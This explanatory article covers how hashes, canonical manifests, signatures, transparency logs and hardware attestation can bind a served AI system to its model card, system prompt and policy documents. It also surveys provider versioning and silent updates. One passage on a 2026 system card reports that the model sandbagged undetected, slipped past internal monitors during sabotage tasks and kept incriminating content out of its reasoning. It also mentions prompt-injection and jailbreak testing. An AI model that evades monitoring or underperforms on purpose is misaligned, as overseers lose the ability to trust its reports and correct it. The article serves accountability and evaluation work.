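# Model cards and hash-bound attestations: linking a deployed AI system to its model, system prompt and policy documents

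## What hashes, signatures and attestations can show

A model card is a document in which a developer describes a trained AI model's intended uses, test results, data and limits. A system card covers a whole deployed system, including its safeguards, and a policy document sets rules for how people may use a system or how it must behave. Buyers and regulators rely on these documents when deciding whether to approve a system. But users reach the service over a network, and its provider can change it at any time without updating the documents. Hashes, digital signatures, transparency logs and hardware attestations are ways to link the running service to the documents.

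Suppose a hospital's safety committee reads the model card for an AI assistant that drafts discharge letters, judges the test results good enough, and approves the assistant. Six months later, the committee wants to know whether the same system is running. It cannot tell from the model card, the contract, or the model name that the hospital's software puts into every request.

A name identifies a system only weakly, because the provider decides which configuration it refers to. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) defines the condition the hospital needs. An identifier is stable if it resolves to the same configuration every time someone relies on it, which here means every request from the hospital over six months. If it is not stable, the old test results may still be true of the system the testers saw, but nobody can tell whether this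 week's letters came from that system. The hospital must then either repeat its tests on a fixed schedule or treat every letter as the work of an untested system.

Ristea and Mavroudis also tested `system_fingerprint`, the most detailed identifier they could find from a provider. OpenAI returned this field with responses as a label for the configuration behind them. Between March and May 2026, the researchers sent one fixed prompt, with fixed settings, to six model names and collected 69,600 fingerprints. A dated snapshot of GPT-4o from May 2024 varied least, with 37 different fingerprints, while the general name gpt-4.1 returned 223. These counts don't show how often OpenAI changed the models, because OpenAI does not publish exactly what the field depends on, and a request that lands on different hardware might be enough to change it. But the label varies constantly and without explanation,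 so it is no use to the hospital as a warning.

### The parts of a configuration

The hospital's "assistant" is a configuration, meaning everything that shapes the system's behaviour. The table follows Ristea and Mavroudis's list of its parts. Some parts are files, which can be hashed directly. Others are settings that someone must write down before they can be hashed, and a few are things a hash cannot cover.

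| Part | What it is | What a hash can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's learned numbers, usually spread over several large files | All of it |
| System prompt | Instructions that the operator places before the user's messages | The text; if the software fills in a date or a user's name, each session has a different hash |
| Filters | Smaller models and rules that screen requests and answers | Their files, and their thresholds once someone records them |
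| Sampling settings | Numbers such as the temperature, which governs how much chance enters the choice of words | A written record of the settings |
| Serving software | The programs that load the weights and run the model | The program files |
| Tools | Functions the model can call, such as a drug database | The tool's description and local code, but not a remote service behind it |
| Retrieval data | Documents that the system looks up while answering | A frozen copy; a live collection changes with every edit |
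| Hardware | The chips that do the arithmetic | Nothing directly; a manufacturer's certificate can identify a chip |
| Routing | The rules that send a request to one server or another | The written rules, but not the path one request took |

The model card and the usage policy are also files, so anyone can hash them, but they don't run as software. A matching hash on a usage policy confirms which text the hospital is reading but doesn't show how the software behaves.

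### Hashing one file

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) specifies in its *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), returns 256 bits, usually in the form of 64 hexadecimal digits. Programmers check their implementations against published test vectors. For the three letters "abc", Eastlake and Hansen (2011), in *SHAs, HMAC-SHAs, and HKDF*, give this value:

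`ba7816bf 8f01cfea 414140de 5dae2223 b00361a3 96177a9c b410ff61 f20015ad`

Anyone who runs SHA-256 on those letters gets the same result. The function pads its input, cuts it into blocks of 512 bits and mixes the blocks one after another into a running value, so even a 100-gigabyte weight file produces a hash of 64 digits. Changing a single bit of the file will almost certainly change the hash. Nobody can tell from the hashes alone whether someone corrected a comma in the system prompt or replaced the whole prompt.

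NIST calls such functions secure because it is computationally infeasible to find a message that produces a given hash (preimage resistance) or any two different messages that share a hash (collision resistance). Collisions are easier to find because the attacker can choose both messages. A set of *k* messages contains about *k*²/2 pairs, so with 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes a match becomes likely after roughly 2¹²⁸ messages, whereas finding a message with one particular hash takes around 2²⁵⁶ attempts. NIST's *Hash Functions* therefore lists strengths of 128 bits against collisions and 256 bits against preimages.

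The difference matters to the hospital because the provider writes the files. An outsider who wants to replace an approved file with a doctored one without changing the hash has to match a file that already exists. NIST treats resistance to this attack as a separate property, second-preimage resistance. For SHA-256, its strength in bits is 256 minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of blocks in the file, so it falls slightly as the file grows. A weight file of 2⁴⁰ bits, about 137 gigabytes, has 2³¹ blocks, which leaves 225 bits. A dishonest provider has more freedom. It could look for two prompts with the same hash before the approval, submit the harmless one and later run the other, and only collision resistance protects against this.

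Preimage resistance does not hide a text that other people can guess. If a provider publishes the hash of a secret system prompt, a competitor can test a guess at the wording by hashing it and comparing the two hashes. A careful provider therefore hashes the prompt together with a long random number and keeps both secret until it needs to reveal them. Cryptographers call the published hash a commitment.

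### One hash for many files

To describe a whole configuration, a provider can write a manifest, which lists the components with their identifiers and hashes, and then hash the manifest itself. Software often stores such lists in JSON, a text format that allows many spellings of the same data. These two lines are equivalent to a program that reads them:

`{"temperature": 0.70, "model": "assistant-3"}`

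`{"model":"assistant-3","temperature":0.7}`

The two forms are different strings of bytes, so their hashes don't match. If the provider's software writes one form and the hospital's writes the other, the hospital gets a false alarm.

The remedy is a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing each piece of data. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, 2020) removes white space between elements, writes numbers in one fixed style, sorts the names inside each object and encodes the result in UTF-8, the usual encoding for text. In its worked example, 4.50 becomes 4.5, 2e-3 becomes 0.002, and a field called "literals" moves from last place to first. Lists keep their order. Text inside quotation marks is left unchanged, which suits a system prompt because an extra space in the prompt reaches the model and so ought to change the hash.

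The scheme handles numbers at double precision, which cannot represent every long integer, so two neighbouring 17-digit random seeds may produce the same canonical text and therefore the same hash. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as strings.

A plain manifest has a drawback. To check one entry against the manifest's hash, the hospital needs the entire list, and the provider may not want to hand it over. A Merkle tree gets round this. Take four files, A to D. The provider hashes each file, joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the pair, does the same with C and D, and then hashes the two results together. With H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two values end to end, the top of the tree is

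`root = H( H( H(A) ‖ H(B) ) ‖ H( H(C) ‖ H(D) ) )`

A change to any file changes the root. To show that C belongs to the set, the provider supplies C, the hash of D and the joint hash of A and B; the hospital works its way up and compares its result with the root. For 1,024 files such a proof takes ten hashes. The hospital could check the system prompt in this way without ever receiving the weights or the rest of the list. (Working designs put different prefixes before files and before pairs, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a file.)

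### Signatures, nonces and transparency logs

A hash does not show who computed it, so whoever can replace a model card on a website can also replace the hash printed beside it. Digital signatures address this with two linked keys, a private one that the provider keeps and a public one that it publishes. The provider computes a signature from the manifest's hash and the private key. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but only someone with the private key can make it, as long as the signature scheme is secure. If the check succeeds, the hospital knows that a holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. It still needs a reason to believe that the key belongs to the provider, normally a certificate from a body it trusts, and it has to assume that nobody has stolen the private key.

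Signing a record also does not make its contents true. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, considers signed logs of what an AI agent did. The logging software itself supplies every field in the log, so if someone silently replaces the model, the software goes on producing well-formed records signed with the same key.

A statement that was correct when the provider signed it in January still has a valid signature in July, even if it is no longer true. To rule out a replay, the hospital picks an unpredictable number, called a nonce, and requires the provider to include it in what it signs. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) describes this method and two others: signed timestamps, which depend on a clock that both sides trust, and epoch identifiers, which a third party sends to everyone at intervals.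 The document comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind most internet protocols, and sets out the general vocabulary of remote attestation. It also notes that although a nonce shows that the signing happened after the hospital chose the number, the facts in the statement may be older, for instance if the machine recorded them when it started up.

A provider could still sign two manifests and show one to the hospital and the other to a regulator. A transparency log makes this much harder to hide. The log's operator adds each signed manifest to a growing Merkle tree and regularly signs the current root. The provider can then prove to the hospital that its manifest is in the tree, and anyone who kept an earlier root can demand proof that the new tree only adds entries to the old one. A dishonest operator might maintain two trees, so observers have to compare the roots they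 receive. Website certificates already go through such logs. A log can contain false manifests, but the provider cannot later withdraw or backdate them unnoticed.

### Remote attestation, step by step

With the methods described so far, the hospital must take the provider's word for what its servers run. Remote attestation uses hardware to provide part of that assurance. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish three main roles: an attester, which produces evidence about its own state; a verifier, which appraises the evidence; and a relying party, which acts on the outcome. In one of their examples, a healthcare system might refuse to send electronic records to a machine not known to be in a good state. For the discharge letters, the provider's server is the attester and the hospital's records system is the relying party. The verifier can be the hospital's own software or an outside service that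 the hospital trusts.

1. The server measures its software. Code in read-only memory hashes the program that starts the machine, that program hashes the core of the operating system, and the core can go on to hash the application. Each layer does this before the next one starts. In a common design a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), keeps the measurements in registers that software can extend but not overwrite: the new value is the hash of the old value joined to the latest measurement. The final value therefore depends on every component and on their order.
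2. The chip signs the register values together with the verifier's nonce, using a private key that the hardware protects.
3. The verifier checks the signature, usually by way of a certificate in which the chip's manufacturer vouches for the key. It then compares the measurements with reference values, the known-good hashes for the approved software.
4. The verifier issues a signed result, and the hospital's system accepts or refuses the server under its own policy. Until a satisfactory result arrives, it treats the server as unapproved and sends no records.

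Measuring an entire machine means trusting a great deal of software. A trusted execution environment (TEE) reduces how much software must be trusted. The processor sets aside an isolated area that the machine's operator cannot ordinarily read or alter, and it measures what goes into that area. Ristea and Mavroudis describe how a provider could run a model this way. The provider would commit to the weights and serving configuration at the start, and the hardware would certify that a particular signing key belongs to the environment holding them. A signature on an answer can then be traced to that configuration without the hospital seeing the weights.

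Sokolov tested the basic protocol on a workstation with a software imitation of a TPM. One register held a placeholder instead of an actual model's hash, and the signed statement included a nonce and the hash of an agent's recorded outcome. The verifier accepted the matching case, flagged a changed model value as a mismatch, marked an old statement replayed under a new nonce as expired, and rejected a forged outcome attached to a genuine statement. These results show that the protocol's logic works, but the experiment did not test how well real chips resist attack.

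A common weakness of attestation is that it covers only what the designers chose to measure, and many deployments measure the boot process but not the model. A server could also load the approved program and then fetch its system prompt from an unmeasured database, which would let the provider change the prompt while every check still passes.

The hospital also has to trust the manufacturer. Birkholz and colleagues warn that anyone who compromises the attester, or the factory process that puts keys into it, can forge evidence, and that physical possession of a machine makes further attacks possible. A provider normally possesses its servers, so Ristea and Mavroudis exclude the case of a provider who controls the attestation infrastructure from end to end. I would be equally wary of reference values that come from the provider alone. Unless someone connects them to the configuration that the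 testers examined, a match shows only that the provider is running what it now says it is running.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Sales material tends to reduce all of this to the word "verified". The hospital could mean any of four things by that word, and each requires a different tool.

1. *The document is unaltered.* A hash supports this, provided that the hospital got the original hash from a source it trusts. The claim can hold for the model card of a system that the provider switched off months ago.
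2. *A named party signed the document.* This takes a digital signature and a certificate that ties the key to the name. A log entry adds a public record of the signed statement. A provider can sign an inaccurate card, and the signature will be perfectly valid.
3. *This machine loaded this software.* Remote attestation supports the claim, for the components that the machine measured, if the hardware is sound and a nonce or timestamp shows that the evidence is recent. It does not by itself connect a particular discharge letter to that machine.
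4. *This computation produced this answer.* Here the hospital needs a link from the individual letter to the computation. Measured code inside a TEE can sign each answer, perhaps as part of a receipt for the session, and the hospital then relies on the hardware and on that code being correct. Zero-knowledge proofs can support the claim by mathematics, without trust in the provider's hardware.

Sokolov explains why the fourth claim often can't be checked simply by running the model again on the same input. Many systems select words partly at random, so a second run gives a different letter. Recording the random seed helps only if the generator restarts from it under a fixed algorithm. Even then, parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. An honest provider's rerun can therefore differ from the first answer.

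## What a model card records: the 2019 template and a 2026 system card

The hospital's safety committee approved its assistant based on a model card. Hashes and attestations can at best link the running service to what the developer wrote in that card, so the card's contents matter. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format and was presented at a conference in January 2019. Researchers had recently found that commercial face recognition systems already in use made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report such results at release, in a one- or two-page record.

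The template has nine sections. The right-hand column shows how Mitchell and colleagues filled them in for a small model that detects smiles in photographs.

| Section | What the developer writes, and why | The smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, licence and contact, so that readers can match known bugs to the right version | Version 1, 2018, from Google and the University of Toronto; a convolutional neural network |
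| Intended use | The purposes and users the developer had in mind, and uses out of scope, much like a warning label on a toy | Cartoon smiles, descriptions for blind people, finding smiling photos; not for detecting emotion |
| Factors | Groups, instruments and surroundings that may affect performance, and which of them the developer tested | Tested for gender and age; race, skin type, camera and lighting may also matter |
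| Metrics | The measures, thresholds and margins of error, with reasons for choosing them | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | The test datasets, why the developer chose them and how it prepared them | The test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | The same details if possible, otherwise at least the mix of groups | The training portion of CelebA |
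| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor alone and for combinations, to expose uneven performance | Error rates by gender, by age and by both together |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and what the developer did about them | The faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns and further tests | No data on skin type; only two gender categories |

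The stated reason for the out-of-scope entry is that the people who labelled the photographs judged physical appearance, not feelings. A shop that used the detector to measure customer satisfaction would be relying on information the labels don't contain.

The results by group use four error rates. The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the detector marks as smiling, and the false negative rate is the share of smiles it misses. The false discovery rate is the share of "smiling" predictions that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of "not smiling" predictions that are wrong. Overall, the four rates lie between 0.04 and 0.14, but the false discovery rate is much higher for older men than for other groups, and men as a whole have a higher false negative rate than women.

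One rate alone could mislead a buyer, because the false discovery rate (the share of "smiling" verdicts that are wrong) also depends on how many people in a group are smiling. A detector might miss 10% of smiles and wrongly mark 5% of unsmiling faces as smiling. If 60 people out of 100 are smiling, it gives 54 correct "smiling" verdicts and 2 wrong ones, so about 4% are wrong. If only 20 are smiling, it gives 18 correct verdicts and 4 wrong ones, so about 18% are wrong.

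Mitchell and colleagues also wrote a card comparing two versions of a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5's performance was much more even. They concluded that every new release needs an updated card. However, their template records the version only as text the developer types in, and it has no field for a hash.

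### OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra

The template suits a model built for a single task. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard evaluation reports, points out that the original guidance predates general-purpose models and has no dedicated place for safety evaluations or risk assessments. Developers of the most capable models now cover these in system cards, which are far longer.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026. The first nine chapters cover training data, internal deployment, harmful requests, resistance to attack, health, hallucinations, alignment (roughly, whether the model respects the limits its developer intended) and monitorability (whether overseers can catch misbehaviour, for instance by reading the model's written reasoning). The tenth, which starts 70 pages in, assesses dangerous capabilities under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy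 on capability thresholds and the safeguards they require. Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Many of the results are scores on specific tests. The average success rate of defences against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. In a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, attackers get *n* attempts and can adapt over several turns, and the model passes only if all *n* attempts fail. A model that resisted 99% of independent attempts would withstand 100 of them only 37% of the time, so a score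 on this test means little without the number of attempts.

OpenAI ran these tests on different configurations. It ran its benchmarks of difficult harmful requests without system-level safeguards, to check that the model's own behaviour was good enough. The jailbreak tests also left out its production classifiers. For users under 18, however, the testers kept the age protections in place, and they ran prompts about self-harm and violence with an extra safeguard that combines warning signs across conversations. A hospital calling Astra gets the model plus whatever safeguards OpenAI is running at the time. Testing without safeguards is sensible and probably makes the full system look less safe than it is, but because the configurations varied, no single manifest could describe the system behind every score in the card.

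The card also reports unfavorable findings. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. On 9 September OpenAI added a note that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

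The hospital would find less information for identifying the system. The chapters on training, internal deployment and model safety contain no hash of the weights or any other file, and they do not reproduce ChatGPT's system prompt. They cite the Preparedness Framework and the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, by title, without an edition or date. The table of contents lists no heading for any of this missing information in the first nine chapters.

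A product name is a poor substitute for a version identifier. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch, so a score listed for "GPT-5.6 Sol" may not belong to the version described in GPT-5.6 Sol's own card. Willison (2026) reports in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that customers request the newer GPT-6.2 Astra as `gpt-6.2-astra`, which also has no date.

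OpenAI could publish a hash of the weights with little effort and without exposing them. The system prompt is harder to document. OpenAI could print the one in ChatGPT or publish a commitment to it, but when a hospital builds on Astra through OpenAI's API, the hospital or its software supplier writes the prompt, so OpenAI cannot document it in advance.

OpenAI also revised the card on three dates in September, adding appendices on two smaller models and on a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. Its *Deployment safety* page lists further addenda, including one that adds a model called GPT-6.1 Terra to the Astra card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, also has a change log. Google DeepMind's revisions are harder to trace because its *Model cards* index gives a single "published or updated" date for each card. In *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), the company reserves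 the right to add evaluations "as the model is improved or revised". A committee that files "the model card" without a date or a copy may not be able to find the text it approved.

Anthropic's cards show why a hash of the weights would not be enough to identify a deployed system. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of one model. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next release, calling the two "the same underlying model" in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If the two share weight files, only a manifest that includes the safeguards could distinguish Fable from Mythos.

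Safeguards can also change which model answers. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to the changelog, dated 11 June, Anthropic updated its description of one group of safeguards because they now included a fallback to a model from another line, Opus.

### Cards stored beside the weights

Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, can publish the model card alongside the weights. On Hugging Face, a widely used host, the card is the README file of the repository that holds the weights. The repository uses Git, a version-control system in which a commit identifier identifies the state of every file at one moment, and the site shows a SHA-256 hash for each large file. A hospital that runs such a model itself can record the commit identifier, keep the card and weights from that commit, and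 check its copy of the weights against the hashes on the site.

The quality of a model card still depends on whoever uploads it. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 model cards, lists tools for writing them, such as a Hugging Face application for creating cards from scratch and a community guide to their structure. It also found that cards had a moderate effect on downloads, which gives developers some reason to write them.

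Customers lose much of the advantage when someone else runs the model. Google's Gemma 4 is an open-weight model that customers can also use as a hosted service. Google Cloud's *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT* page lists the service as `gemma-4-26b-a4b-it-maas`, released on 3 April 2026, and links to a model card in a separate catalogue. The customer can read the card and download the public weights, but has to trust Google that the service runs those weights.

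### Policy documents and their versions

A card usually depends on other documents that set rules. A usage policy states what customers may do with a system. A model specification describes how the model should behave; Anthropic calls its version a constitution. Risk frameworks such as the Preparedness Framework specify which tests and safeguards the developer must use for a dangerous capability.

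Companies version these texts in different ways. A usage policy normally has an effective date, and a new version often replaces the old one at the same web address. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec in dated editions. Anthropic replaced its 2023 constitution with a much longer one in January 2026, so "constitution" without a date is ambiguous. Anthropic's risk framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), has version numbers, and the Claude Mythos Preview card has a section on the move from RSP 2.0 to RSP 3.0.

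Policy versions affect the scores as well as the rules. OpenAI's main measure for harmful requests is the share of cases in which its safety policies do not disallow the model's response or actions. If OpenAI tightened those policies, the same answers from the same weights would score lower. The company cautions that policies, graders and datasets evolve, and that readers should generally not compare scores across cards. Without the policy version, a reader doesn't know exactly what a score measured. Printing a date and a hash beside each policy's title would identify the version used.

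### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models and practices. The average was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. The researchers had changed the indicators and added companies, so reduced disclosure may not explain the whole fall, but some companies had stopped publishing information that they used to disclose.

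Test results were relatively easy to find, but companies often described their methods in too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the results. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, which matters because a model can do well on questions it was trained on.

Disclosure about permitted uses improved in the 2024 edition, when several companies explained how their usage policies work and how they enforce them. In 2025, companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than the rest, mostly because they disclosed more about downstream matters such as usage policies. The hospital can't tell from a high total whether a company publishes its system prompts, because the total also covers unrelated subjects such as data labour and energy use.

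### Descriptive and normative claims

Some sentences in a card describe what a system does, and others prescribe what it or its users should do. The statement that the smile detector has a higher false discovery rate for older men is descriptive, and anyone with the model and suitable photographs could test whether it is true. The toxicity card's statement that the classifier is not intended for fully automated moderation is normative. A website that uses the classifier to delete comments automatically goes against that statement but doesn't make it false. The hospital would check a descriptive statement by testing the documented configuration, and would check compliance with a normative one by looking at how its staff use the system.

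Some claims depend on both test results and a policy document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low, based on tests and on the RSP's account of which risks to assess.

A hash treats all these sentences as bytes, so an edit to any of them changes it. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company documents, recorded two versions of the web page for GPT-5's system card in early September 2026, with what appear to be their SHA-256 hashes. The hashes differ, although ConductAtlas reports that OpenAI changed only links and references, not the safety assessment.

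A matching hash does not make a card accurate. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its creators' integrity. They doubted that standard formats could prevent misleading results in the near term, so they also recommended outside audits. Cards can also contain honest mistakes. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations. A hospital that downloaded the card on 3 September and checked its hash the same day would have found a match, even though the health scores were wrong.

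## Nine providers: can a published evaluation be traced to the model being served?

To rely on a published test result, the hospital has to connect the system the developer tested to the model name in its own requests, and that name to the configuration that answers them. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) looked for both connections at nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They did not find both at any of the nine.

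They also examined seven inference hosts, companies that run models, often other developers', on their own servers: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate. They study silent updates, which are changes to a served system's behaviour that the provider does not disclose with a named version and date. Tightening a safety filter without telling anyone counts as a silent update, even though the model's weights stay the same.

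### The Silent Updates Scorecard

The scorecard has 29 questions for the nine providers, covering versioning, change logs, differences between a company's chatbot and its API, the retirement of old models, the traceability of safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. Four more questions apply only to hosts. Most answers earn one point or none, but a few, such as the days of notice before a model's retirement, earn up to three. The maximum score for a provider is 37.

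One rater scored every company from public documents and ordinary API access, and saved a source and passage for each score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not rescore the companies, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. When all nine companies scored zero on a question, the researchers searched manuals, archived pages and appendices for a counterexample. The zeros are therefore more reliable than differences of a point or two between companies.

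The average was 16.4 points, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. Meta's score may be low partly because its hosted API was in preview or behind a waiting list for some of the study. Cohere scored 22, but the two chatbot questions don't apply to it, so it earned a slightly larger share of its available points than OpenAI did (62.9% against 62.2%). The answers to individual questions are more useful to the hospital than the totals, since a company can collect points for long retirement notices without making any evaluation traceable.

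| What an outsider can find | Companies |
|---|---|
| Model identifiers that contain a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A page of release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Quantitative safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 of 9 |
| Documentation of an identifier that customers can pin to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Terms of service that permit benchmarking | 3 of 9 |
| A central list of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 of 9 |
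| Release notes that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to match an API response to the evaluation of the system behind it | 0 of 9 |
| A usage policy tied to a model version | 0 of 9 |
| The snapshot behind the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 |

Most of these companies test their models and publish the results, and six of the nine repeat substantial evaluations for major releases. Their release notes cover launches and prices in detail, but only three or four companies (the paper gives both figures) describe changes in the behaviour of existing versions.

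Anthropic is the only provider that names the snapshot it tested. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, it has documented its model identifiers as fixed snapshots, although they contain no date. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, it states that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall call this a partial success. Some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards, so not all of the figures describe the model customers receive.

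Anthropic's zero on matching responses to evaluations depends on a strict reading of the question. The rubric gives a company the point if an outsider can use public information to connect the model in the API to a specific published evaluation, which is arguably possible for Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers withheld the point because no public information lets an outsider verify that the weights, system prompt and filters behind the identifier are the ones Anthropic tested. The hospital could match the model's name to the card, but would have to take Anthropic's word that the system being served is the one it tested.

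Independent testing of the model is an alternative, but contracts may restrict it. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services for competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall count this as a restriction on benchmarking because a provider could apply it that way. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause in July 2025, and press reports gave benchmarking as one of the concerns. The broader clauses are probably less of a risk to a hospital testing its own letter-writing assistant than to a competing laboratory, because the hospital is not building a rival model.

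### GPT-5: from the system card to the API

GPT-5 is one of the best-documented models in the sample. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) labels the fast model `gpt-5-main` and the reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, `gpt-5-thinking`. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives the names developers use, which are `gpt-5` for the reasoning model in the API and `gpt-5-chat-latest` for the non-reasoning model from ChatGPT. The hospital can use both documents to match the card's labels to the names in its software.

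A wrong match would give the hospital a misleading picture of the model's safety. In one test, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) into requests for help with non-violent crime. The share of answers that were not unsafe was 0.995 for `gpt-5-thinking` and 0.934 for `gpt-5-main`, or 5 and 66 unsafe answers per thousand. The hospital also can't turn one model into the other by setting the reasoning effort to its minimum, because OpenAI warns that `gpt-5` with minimal reasoning is a different model from the one in ChatGPT.

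The next step is to link `gpt-5` to a fixed snapshot. The system card does not identify the snapshot OpenAI tested. The API offers `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, which is a reasonable guess because OpenAI published the card on 7 August 2025, but an auditor can't treat a shared date as proof. The safety policy is missing too. OpenAI had other models grade the answers against its policies, and Abraham and Bucknall point out that an outsider can't determine which revision applied.

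Tracing an evaluation to the model being served is harder for ChatGPT users, because a router chooses a model for each request. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals such as how often users switch models. Once a user reaches a usage limit, smaller "mini" models take over. A doctor who asks the same question in the morning and the evening could get answers from two models with different safety scores. OpenAI also offered `gpt-5-thinking-pro`, a variant that uses extra computation in parallel, but did not rerun its safety evaluations in that setting because it considered the results for `gpt-5-thinking` a good enough proxy.

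OpenAI was still using labels of this kind seven months later, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), where the model appears as `gpt-5.4-thinking`.

### One alias, eleven models

An alias can keep working for years while the provider replaces the model behind it. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) gives a dated history for the name `deepseek-chat`:

| Date | Model behind `deepseek-chat` | Change that DeepSeek reported |
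|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | Instruction-following score up from 63.9% to 77.6% |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | Score on a mathematics test up from 55% to 71% |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | General and coding models merged |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | Better mathematics, coding and writing |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | New model |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | Score on a mathematics competition up from 39.6% to 59.4%; new writing style |
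| 21 August 2025 | V3.1, non-thinking mode | One model with two modes |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus, non-thinking mode | Less mixing of Chinese and English |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp, non-thinking mode | Details in a separate document |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2, non-thinking mode | Details in a separate document |
| By 24 April 2026 | V4-Flash, non-thinking mode | Name due to end on 24 July 2026 |

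Suppose the hospital had tested `deepseek-chat` in February 2025 and approved its letters. By April, the same requests would have gone to a model that DeepSeek had deliberately given a different writing style. The model name would have been the same, so the hospital could not have known from it that the letters needed another review.

DeepSeek did publish a version and date for each change, so a customer who kept the dates of its requests could work out which listed model was behind the alias on a given day. But the log's entries for `deepseek-chat` report gains in mathematics, coding and writing without giving any safety results, and DeepSeek scored zero on all seven of the scorecard's questions about traceable safety evaluations. With no company safety score to trace, the re-pointing mainly affects people who ran their own tests.

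A version number in a name doesn't guarantee a fixed model either. DeepSeek introduced `deepseek-v4-flash` in April 2026. On 31 July it switched that name to a newly post-trained model with the same architecture and size. On 10 September it retired V4 Flash and temporarily routed the name to V4.1 Flash, which belongs to a new architecture family and can process images. A customer who never changed the name would have used three models in under five months. All nine companies have versioned identifiers, but the hospital also needs a promise that the provider will not point them to different models.

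### Referential stability

Ristea and Mavroudis give a formal account of what an identifier has to do. They call the link between names and systems a resolution and write it as a mapping:

`r : I → S ∪ {⊥}`

Here *I* is the set of identifiers, such as model names, and *S* is the set of configurations that matter for the kind of claim in question. The symbol ⊥ means that an identifier leads to no configuration, as when a name no longer works. The same name can lead to different configurations at different times or for different users, so r(i; c) is the configuration that identifier *i* leads to in circumstances *c*. A context *C* is a collection of circumstances, such as every request from the hospital's account between January and June.

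The resolution of *i* is stable over *C* if r(i; c) is the same for every *c* in *C*. Ristea and Mavroudis call this property referential stability. A claim that a name is stable must therefore specify the period and the users it covers. Going by DeepSeek's log alone, and counting only changes of model, `deepseek-chat` was stable from January to mid-March 2025 but unstable over any period that spans 24 March.

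A safety claim about *i*, intended for use in *C*, is bound if the resolution is stable over *C* and r(i) is not ⊥. Otherwise the claim is unbound. Take the claim that a model refuses 99% of harmful requests. It contains two assertions:

1. Somebody tested a configuration, and it refused 99% of harmful requests.
2. The requests that people now send to this model name reach that configuration.

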